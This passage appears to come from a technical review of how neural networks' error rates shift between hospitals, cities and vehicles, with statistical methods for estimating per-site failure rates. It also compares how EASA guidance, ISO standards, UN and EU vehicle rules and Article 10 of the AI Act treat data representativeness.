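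Part of such a gap may arise because the new site is harder. *WILDS* controlled for this in a task of finding wheat heads in photographs of fields. A network trained partly on images from the test countries scored 63.3% on those countries, and one trained only on other countries scored 49.6%. Difficulty can't explain that difference, because both networks were tested on the same countries. The Camelyon17 comparison had no such control.

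### Have newer models solved the problem?

Pathology networks now usually start from foundation models, which learn general features from large collections of unlabelled slides. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 of these models on Camelyon slides. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from each model's features with a balanced accuracy of 91–100%. They then measured how often an image lay at least as close to images of the other tissue type from its own hospital as to images of the same tissue type from other hospitals. This was true for 9% of images with the best model and 99% with the worst. The models that did badly on this measure also lost more accuracy when the training data linked tumours to particular hospitals.

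A change of scanner alone can change a model's results. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset in which several scanners had recorded the same tissue, and found that foundation models suffered from scanner bias. The patients and disease were the same across scanners, so only the appearance of the images differed.

Corrections reduce the differences between hospitals but don't remove them. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) raised an index of robustness between hospitals for every model it tested, by 0.048 to 0.366 on a scale from 0 to 1. That index describes a model's features, so it can't be converted into an error rate at a new hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports an earlier study in which performance still dropped between centres after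 stain colours were standardised and features were corrected. Accuracy is also not a good guide to stability. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (2026) found only a weak inverse relationship between the two.

Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested a product already on the market in three Turkish hospitals and one Bulgarian hospital. They used the manufacturer's threshold throughout and checked the results for 940 patients against CT scans. The results for consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material, varied widely:

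| Measure | Lowest hospital | Highest hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with consolidation | 4.7% | 27.8% |
| Cases detected | 43% | 86% |
| Patients without it correctly cleared | 73% | 92% |
| Alarms that were correct | 7% | 72% |

The 43% is based on only 14 patients, and the differences in false alarms were statistically significant but those in detection were not. At the hospital where 4.7% of patients had consolidation, 7% of alarms were correct. Even with the best detection and clearance rates in the table, only about 35% would have been correct, so the shortfall is due partly to the patient mix and partly to the product's performance there. The hospitals used different X-ray machines, but Basar and colleagues warn that they can't tell from their study which differences were responsible. They included only patients who had also had a CT scan, so the shares don't describe everyone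 who has a chest X-ray.

### From one city to another

Driving software also tends to do worse in a new city. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which path errors and collision rates rose substantially when planning software was used in a new city without further training.

Road layout and traffic rules account for some of the difficulty. Wang and colleagues tested software that receives positions and maps instead of images. Software trained in Boston reached its goal in 42% of simulated Singapore scenarios. After further training with copies of itself on Singapore's map, it succeeded in more than 90%.

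However, a loss is not inevitable. *TerraZero* (2026) similarly trained software through practice in simulation, using only American cities, where traffic keeps right. This software scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, compared with 0.748 for software whose training included Singapore. The American-trained software had apparently learned to follow the lanes rather than keep to one side. Neither study tested whether a camera network would recognise unfamiliar signs or vehicles.

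A detector also has to find different things in different street scenes. In *When the City Teaches the Car* (2026), a detector trained in a simulated rural town scored an average precision of only 59.2% for cars in a simulated city. Further training on labels generated from roadside sensors improved it, and it then detected cyclists better than a detector trained only in the city (76.1% against 68.5%).

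The position of a vehicle's camera can affect a network's inputs as much as where the vehicle drives. Suppose a network trained on images from a camera 1.3 metres above the road is installed in a van whose camera is at 2.5 metres. The feet of a pedestrian 20 metres from the van appear as far below the horizon as the feet of a pedestrian 10.4 metres away did in training. A network that judges distance by that cue would underestimate the distance by almost half. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) measured how changing the vehicle type affects camera-based detectors and concluded that one model won't necessarily suit a whole fleet. Re-rendering existing data as the new cameras would have recorded it closed much of the performance gap.

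A network can also adapt as it runs. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, tested this on networks that plan a car's path directly from sensor data, using recordings degraded by effects such as fog, changes in brightness and noise. After each new observation, the method adjusted about 0.1% of the parameters to make the network's detections more confident and to bring its earlier prediction closer to where the car had gone. On average, this recovered only 36% of the path error and 30% of the collisions that the degradation had added. The degradation was artificial, so the recovery in a new city could differ. Adaptation also makes assessment harder, because the network in use is no longer exactly the one the assessor tested.

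Wayve, a British developer, reports more successful adaptation. Its software did as well in the United States as in Britain after training on 500 hours of American data, according to UK Tech News' *Wayve's AI driving model successfully adapts to US behaviours* (2025). ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports an eightfold improvement on a new type of vehicle after 100 hours of data from it. Wayve then drove one model through 90 cities without retraining, 62% of them new to its test fleet (Wayve, 2025). These results suggest that varied training data reduce the loss, but they don't include failure rates. The tour lasted about 10,000 supervised hours, or about 110 per city. Even without a failure in a city, 110 hours would show only that failures there happen less than about once every 37 hours.

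### Mix, appearance and time

A site's overall error rate is the average of its error rates in each condition, weighted by each condition's share of the inputs. Two sites can differ because they have different mixes of the same conditions, or because the same condition produces different images. The mix of conditions and the images each condition produces can also change over time.

Two sites can differ because they have different mixes of the same conditions, or because the same condition produces different images at each site. Both the mix and the images a condition produces can also change over time.

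Suppose a network errs on 2% of X-rays from fixed machines and 8% of those from portable machines. If portable machines take 10% of the images at one hospital and 80% at another, the overall error rates should be 2.6% and 6.8%. The assessor can correct for this difference by counting the images from each type of machine and reweighting the two error rates, which requires no new labels. If the second hospital's error rate is actually 11%, the other 4.2 points must come from differences within the two categories, such as another make of scanner, sicker patients or a different standard for labelling. Reweighting by machine type can't correct for those, so the assessor needs labelled images from the second hospital, and the hospital may need to change its equipment settings or have the network retrained.

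Change over time limits how long an estimate remains valid. Some changes are regular, like those of Finnish road surfaces with the seasons, and a full year of data can cover them. Others are permanent. In one *WILDS* task, networks classified satellite images taken in 2016 or later. Accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% when the training data included some images from that period, and 32.3% when all the training images dated from before 2013. According to *TRIAGE*, a review of medical AI, a model can degrade unnoticed as devices, clinical practice and disease prevalence change. The remedy is to estimate the distribution again at intervals and after any known change.

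Deploying a network can change its input distribution. Suppose 10% of a clinic's X-rays are hard to read, and a network errs on 15% of those and 2% of the rest, or 3.3% overall. Once the network is in use, staff repeat every hard-to-read X-ray once, and half of the repeats are still hard to read. Every 1,000 original images now lead to 100 repeats, which raises the error rate per image to 3.8%, although the network and the patients have not changed. Data collected before deployment would not have included the repeats.

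### An average that hides a hospital

Suppose 20 hospitals use the same network. It errs on 0.5% of images at 19 of them and on 12% at the last, a small hospital that contributes 2% of all images. The overall error rate is

$$0.98\times0.5\%+0.02\times12\%=0.73\%.$$

A random sample of 5,000 images from all the hospitals would contain about 36 errors, and the 95% upper bound on the overall error rate would be about 0.93%. The network would pass a requirement of 1%, even though one hospital has 24 times the error rate of the others. Breaking the same sample down by site would reveal the problem, because the network would misread about 12 of the 100 images from the small hospital. *TRIAGE* recommends reporting results for each site as well as pooled averages.

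For a claim about hospitals that have yet to install the network, the number of hospitals tested matters more than the number of images. If an assessor tests the network at 20 hospitals chosen at random and it performs acceptably at all of them, it could still perform badly at up to 14% of all hospitals, at 95% confidence. Camelyon17 has data from only five hospitals, which is enough to show that accuracy can fall at a new site but too few to estimate how often it does.

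### Separate, related or imprecise profiles

The most direct solution is to estimate a separate profile and failure rate for every site. This requires the fewest assumptions but a lot of labelling. Showing that the error rate at one hospital is below 1% takes about 300 labelled images with no errors, so 20 hospitals would need about 6,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 images at each hospital.

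A hierarchical model reduces the labelling by treating the sites as related. It assumes that their error rates are draws from a common distribution with mean $\mu$, and gives that distribution the weight of $\nu$ observations. For a site with $f$ errors in $n$ images, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\nu\mu+f}{\nu+n}.$$

With $\mu=0.5\%$ and $\nu=400$, a hospital with no errors in 100 images gets an estimate of 0.4%, which is more sensible than zero. But the small hospital with 12 errors in 100 gets 2.8%, less than a quarter of its true rate. With 240 errors in 2,000 images, the same proportion, its estimate would rise to 10.1%. The more alike the other hospitals are, the larger $\nu$ becomes and the more the model hides an exceptional hospital by pulling its estimate toward $\mu$.

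*More Agents, More Reliable?* applies a hierarchical model of this kind to language models, and its results show how evidence from harder cases affects estimates for simple ones. Two models made no errors in 20 runs on simple cases, but their estimated failure probabilities on those cases ranged up to 7.6% for the first and 13.7% for the second. On harder cases, the first had failed in none of 70 runs and the second in 30. Estimates for one hospital could reasonably use data from others in a similar way if they shared scanners and procedures, but someone would have to show that they did.

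The hierarchical approach can also estimate the profile. Zhao suggests it for small groups of users, and suggests a set of possible profiles where nobody can defend exact frequencies. The imprecise Dirichlet model is a simple way to construct such a set. It adds $s$ imaginary observations to the $M$ real ones without specifying which conditions they belong to. If condition $c$ occurred $m$ times, its estimated probability ranges from

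$$\frac{m}{M+s}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{m+s}{M+s},$$

depending on whether none or all of the imaginary observations belong to it. For 3 sightings of fog in 1,000 frames and $s=2$, the range is 3/1,002 to 5/1,002, or about 0.003 to 0.005. If a detector errs on 30% of foggy frames and 0.5% of others, its overall error rate is between 0.59% and 0.65%.

This range reflects only uncertainty about the prior. The ordinary 95% confidence interval for 3 in 1,000 independent frames is much wider, from about 0.0006 to 0.009. The range also shrinks as the log grows, even if every frame comes from the same town. The set can cover a move to another site only if it includes profiles from different sites. A set with both the inland and coastal fog mixes from the earlier example would give error rates from 3.2% to 14.9%, and more data from either fleet would not narrow that range.

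Recent uses of imprecise profiles mostly concern language models. *More Agents, More Reliable?* presents the Dirichlet formula but doesn't apply it to a usage log, because its authors declared the profile themselves. Letting the share of simple cases vary between 5% and 35%, instead of fixing it at 20%, widened the range of failure probabilities for one system from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* combines a set of priors with a hierarchy of related tasks, but it was designed for tasks that begin in a fresh session. Successive camera frames would violate its independence assumption.

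### One certified figure

Zhao argues that reliability is relative to specified users and conditions, so a claim about it should name the population, the system version, the period of validity and the changes that would require a new assessment. The hospital and driving results support this view. Zhao's article is about language models, but a pneumonia detector's accuracy also depends on where it is used.

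There are practical reasons to want one figure all the same. A manufacturer can't run a full study at every hospital that buys its product, and a small hospital may not have enough cases. The smallest hospital in Basar and colleagues' study contributed 79 patients. Even a perfect result for all of them would leave an upper bound of about 3.8% on the error rate. Buyers also need some common basis for comparing products. (What regulators require of site-specific data is a separate question.)

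An error rate averaged over sites can be used to estimate how many errors a product will make across a whole health service if the weights match actual use, but a particular hospital should be given a different figure. A certificate could state the highest error rate over a published set of profiles and list the scanners and patient groups that the set covers. This would make the product look worse, and the figure would still depend on the error rates within each condition being the same at the new site.

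A small local test can check for large departures from that assumption. Each of the 20 hospitals in the example could label 50 random images before relying on the network, and reject it if it made three or more errors. The test would detect the problem at the hospital with the 12% error rate about 95% of the time, and would wrongly reject the network at an ordinary hospital about 0.2% of the time. Fifty images are far too few to demonstrate an error rate below 1%, so that claim would still depend on the larger study. Each hospital would also have to repeat the test after replacing a scanner or changing which patients it examines.

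## What do aviation and automotive rules require of the data?

Regulators in aviation and road transport want training and test data to represent the conditions in which a network will operate. They mostly leave the developer to choose a measure of representativeness, find the frequencies that measure needs and argue that the result is good enough. Some of the texts are law, some are voluntary standards, and several are still proposals.

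### EASA's guidance of 2024

The most detailed guidance comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which published Issue 02 of its concept paper on Level 1 and Level 2 machine learning in March 2024. Level 1 systems assist people, and Level 2 systems cooperate with them under human oversight. The paper, which is not law, lists objectives for companies seeking approval. For many objectives, it also gives an "anticipated means of compliance", a way of meeting the objective that EASA expects to accept.

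An applicant begins with the operating conditions of the whole aircraft system. Under objective DA-03, the applicant should then define a separate ODD for the part that contains the neural network, and trace each parameter back to the wider conditions where possible. This ODD can include parameters that matter only to a sensor, such as brightness, contrast or blur from vibration. Its ranges may be stricter than the aircraft's, and the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. For camera images, some parameters, such as the weather or the time of year, must be described in words, and EASA wants experts to review these too.

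Under objective DA-04, the applicant must then write data quality requirements covering origin, accuracy, labelling, completeness, representativeness and the independence of the test set. Objective DM-07 requires the applicant to check the data against them. Objective DM-08 requires the check again once the finished network has passed its tests on the hardware it will run on. The applicant must reassess the ODD and confirm that the test data cover all of it "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA does not define the necessary level.

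### Completeness

To assess whether the data are complete, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the data points in each, much as in the aircraft collision-avoidance study. It also suggests plotting the data along the two or three directions in which they vary most. The points should fill the plot evenly, so the developer would thin out dense clusters and add examples to empty areas. Thinning a cluster makes the data less representative if the cluster is dense because the conditions it represents are common.

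The rules are also unclear about how many combinations of conditions the test data must include. Under objective LM-16, the applicant should evaluate the network's performance over all pairs of ODD parameters, while DM-08 refers to the whole ODD. Stefani and colleagues require every relevant combination. Their vertical collision-avoidance network has only a few inputs, but covering every relevant combination takes about 77,000 rows, while about 6,000 well-chosen rows could cover every pair of bins.

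Stefani and colleagues would also let a developer omit combinations with negligible probability, but only if the certification authority accepts this. The developer would then need a joint distribution of the parameters to show which combinations are negligible.

### Representativeness

The means of compliance for representativeness, DM-07-2, calls for data sampled independently and "uniformly (according to the right distribution)" from the input space. The wording is awkward because a sample spread uniformly over weather types would contain as much fog as clear sky. The words in brackets suggest that EASA means the frequencies that occur in operation, which the applicant has to supply.

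EASA lists ordinary statistical tests for comparing parameters such as altitude, time of day or image brightness with a target distribution. It warns that such parameters may be "too shallow" for images, since nobody can list every possible background. For images, it describes a discriminator, a function that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it comes from the right distribution. This probability should be high for familiar datasets and low for unfamiliar ones. The check needs no labels, but its usefulness depends on which unfamiliar datasets the developer tries. A discriminator that correctly rejects indoor photographs might still accept a set of runway images with a tenth of the usual fog.

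EASA tried some of these checks with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, on a network that predicts how much useful life a component has left. Neither the completeness check nor the representativeness check involved images. According to Stefani and colleagues, the completeness check covered only a table of mission patterns against operating environments, and the team judged the result by eye. For representativeness, the team compared the durations of flight phases with Gaussian target distributions. In their August paper, Stefani and colleagues report that the tests could reject data that looked like a good match, and that changing the significance level could reverse the result.

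### A bound on the error in use

Objective LM-04 comes closer to a numerical requirement. It asks for a bound on the generalisation gap $G$, the difference between a network's error during development and its error in use:

$$P(G<\varepsilon)>1-\delta .$$

The guidance sets no values for the tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. One formula it gives for the bound is

$$G<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

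where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ measures the complexity of the family of networks. With $d$ at one million, ten million training images and $\delta=5\%$, the formula gives 0.55. A network with no training errors could then still be wrong on 55% of inputs in use. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

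EASA also accepts bounds computed from the test set, which do not depend on the network's complexity. For 10,000 independent test images, a standard bound of this kind is about 1.4 percentage points. Both kinds of bound hold only if the images are drawn at random from the operational distribution, so EASA treats completeness and representativeness as prerequisites. If the test set has too little fog, the bound is just as tight but may be wrong.

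### From guidance to rules

EASA is revising the guidance and turning it into rules at the same time. It published a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, whose users may be remote or absent. It also renumbers the objectives. Christensen and colleagues match DM-08 to SURK-DA-12 and SU-DA-13 in the proposal. EASA (2026) still called Issue 03 a proposal in a conference paper that September.

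EASA began the rulemaking on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency said that organisations would have to define each system's operational domain, ensure that their data accurately represent the conditions of use, keep datasets traceable and independent, and monitor performance in service. The proposal rules out learning during operation, so the network would stay as the assessor tested it until a controlled update.

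These specifications are generic. A second notice, planned for 2026, is to connect them to the rules for each field of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The current phase of EASA's programme runs until 2027, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

Industry is writing its own standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body. The two organisations set up a joint committee in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. According to EUROCAE, a document with supporting information is due in mid-2027.

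Regulators are likely to rely on the standard. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which concerns hardware for running neural networks in aircraft, expects EASA to recognise it as a means of compliance, which would give companies an accepted way to meet the rules. In its own guidance, EASA expects the committee's work to refine its data quality requirements.

### ISO standards for road vehicles

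ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less consensus than a full international standard needs. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list nine properties that datasets should have under the specification, including completeness, independence, traceability and representativeness. The specification defines a dataset as representative if its distribution corresponds to the environment it is meant to capture and it is "free of biases".

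The specification leaves the choice of classes for this comparison to domain standards or, where there are none, to experts. They define, for example, the boundary between light and heavy rain. Suppose a fleet spends 90% of its time in dry weather, 8% in light rain and 2% in heavy rain, and a test set has 90% dry frames and 10% light rain. With only the classes "dry" and "rain", the test set matches the fleet's conditions exactly. With dry, light rain and heavy rain as separate classes, the total variation distance is 0.02 because the test set has no heavy rain.

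Developers also have to decide which environment the data should represent. ISO 34503 distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from the target operational domain, the real conditions that a vehicle may meet. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare distributions only where the two overlap. That is reasonable for estimating a failure rate inside the ODD, but a car whose ODD excludes dense fog can still drive into it, so testing also has to cover whether the car detects the fog.

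ISO 21448:2022 covers hazards that arise without a fault, for example when a camera works as designed but the network misses a pedestrian. It divides scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The developer tries to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover unknown ones through analysis, varied tests and long drives. Since nobody can list the unknown scenarios, the developer argues that the remaining risk from them meets an acceptance criterion.

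Exposure enters when the developer converts that criterion into a target for testing. An informative annex relates the acceptable rate of harm $A$ to the rate $R$ of hazardous behaviour:

$$A = R\,P_E\,P_C\,P_S .$$

Here $P_E$ is the probability that the behaviour occurs in a scenario where it could cause harm, $P_C$ the probability that nobody then prevents the accident, and $P_S$ the probability that the accident is severe enough to count. Suppose $A$ is one in 100 million per hour and the three probabilities are 5%, 10% and 20%. The hazardous behaviour can then be allowed at most once in 100,000 hours, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours without an occurrence. The required testing time is proportional to $P_E$, so if $P_E$ is really 20%, it rises to 1.2 million hours. The formula uses the frequencies of scenarios but does not cover the distribution of camera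 frames within them.

### Type approval in the European Union and the United Nations

Vehicle makers need type approval, an official confirmation that a design meets the rules, to sell a model in the European Union. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer describes the operational design domain (ODD) and derives nominal, critical and failure scenarios from it. Authorities then combine an audit of the safety case with simulation, track tests and road tests. The manufacturer also reports on safety in service.

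The regulation also requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. A footnote gives an indicative figure of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation, or one per ten million hours, and allows other measures if the manufacturer can justify them. This is the only risk figure in the texts compared here. It applies to the whole vehicle, so it does not determine how closely a perception dataset must match operational inputs.

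UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, is narrower. It requires the manufacturer to declare the conditions under which the system works. As adopted in 2020, it sets a precise limit for cut-ins. If the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision, as that vehicle enters the lane, exceeds

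$$\frac{v_{\mathrm{rel}}}{2\times 6\ \mathrm{m/s^2}}+0.35\ \mathrm{s},$$

where $v_{\mathrm{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. At 10 m/s the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. A tester can apply this limit without knowing how often such cut-ins occur, which makes it easy to enforce but useless for estimating a failure rate. The regulation's requirement to prevent "reasonably foreseeable" collisions does depend on frequencies, but it leaves the cut-off open, as the cut-in study that proposed a 1% chance per hour illustrates.

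### Article 10 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and VDE's *Data requirements under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes data governance as central to the regulation. Article 10 covers the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. They must also have "appropriate statistical properties". Providers must look for gaps in the data and take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system. For a pneumonia detector, that setting could include a hospital's scanners and its mix of patients.

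The Act applies Article 10 to cars and aircraft indirectly, by amending the laws that already govern their approval. Articles 107 and 109 do this for road vehicles and Article 108 for aviation. When the European Commission adopts new rules under those laws for AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account, including Article 10. These amendments have applied since August 2026 at the latest. EASA presents its 2025 notice as a response to them, so Article 10 will affect aircraft developers mainly through the agency's specifications. It will affect vehicle makers when the Commission revises rules such as Regulation 2022/1426.

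By contrast, the Act as adopted in 2024 applies Article 10 directly to high-risk AI in medical devices, starting in August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest.

### The texts compared

| Text | Status | What the developer must specify | Are frequencies required? | Evidence | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since 2024, revision proposed | ODD parameters and ranges, data quality requirements | Yes, as the "right distribution" | Statistical tests, counts per box, expert review | None for the data; applicant proposes an error bound |
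| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary, published 2024 | Properties the datasets must have | Yes, by the definition of representativeness | Comparison over classes the developer justifies | None |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary, published 2022 | Acceptance criteria and validation targets | For scenarios, if the argument uses exposure | Analysis, simulation, tests, long drives | Developer derives one |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Law since 2022 | ODD, scenarios, acceptance criteria | Only indirectly, to estimate the remaining risk | Audit, simulation, track and road tests, reports from service | Indicative $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour; none for the data |
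| UN Regulation 157 | In force since 2021 | Conditions under which the system works | Only indirectly, to decide what is foreseeable | Audit, track and road tests | Limits on driving behaviour; none for the data |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Law since 2024; reaches cars and aircraft through other rules | Intended purpose and setting, data governance | Not by name; "appropriate statistical properties" | Technical documentation, harmonised standards | None |

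### Should "sufficiently representative" have a threshold?

Stefani and colleagues object that EASA's guidance does not specify how to measure completeness and representativeness or which measures are adequate. The same objection applies to Article 10. Two companies could choose different classes and different target distributions for the same data, and one could pass while the other failed. A company could also try several tests and report only the one its data pass. EASA anticipates this last problem and asks applicants to set the requirements for a technique before choosing it.

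The agency leaves the level open mainly because reliable information about the true distributions is hard to get. It cites MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning, which concluded that developers must assess completeness case by case, with several methods and usually a good deal of expert judgement. In its September paper, EASA adds that the effort should be proportionate to the safety risk and to how far people rely on the system. The lawmakers behind the AI Act had a similar difficulty, since one article has to cover both recruitment software and X-ray analysis. The Commission's 2021 proposal required data to be representative, free of errors and complete. The final text qualifies these requirements with "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible", and leaves technical detail to harmonised standards.

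Stefani and colleagues rate a KL divergence below 0.05 as excellent, but they present their thresholds as engineering guidance, not regulatory limits. That caution is justified, because a dataset can score well and still give a misleading failure rate. Suppose fog makes up 1% of use but only 0.01% of a test set. The KL divergence is then 0.036, which rates as excellent. If the network errs on 30% of foggy frames and 0.5% of others, its true error rate is 0.80%, but its expected error rate on the test set is 0.50%.

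A fixed threshold would also be too strict for some networks and too lax for others. If an unrepresentative mix must not shift the overall error rate by more than 0.05 percentage points, the earlier bound allows a total variation distance of about 0.056 for a network whose error rates range from 0.1% to 1%, but only about 0.0017 for one whose error rates range from 0.1% to 30%.

This supports the regulators' refusal to set one number for every system, but it does not justify leaving the test undefined. An authority could require each applicant to state the permitted error in the failure rate, use that error to calculate the largest acceptable distance, and document where the frequencies came from. The taxiing-aircraft example showed that a developer can similarly derive a sample size from a safety requirement. For camera images, the applicant would still have to show that the frames within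 each condition resemble those encountered in operation, and none of these texts prescribes a test for that.
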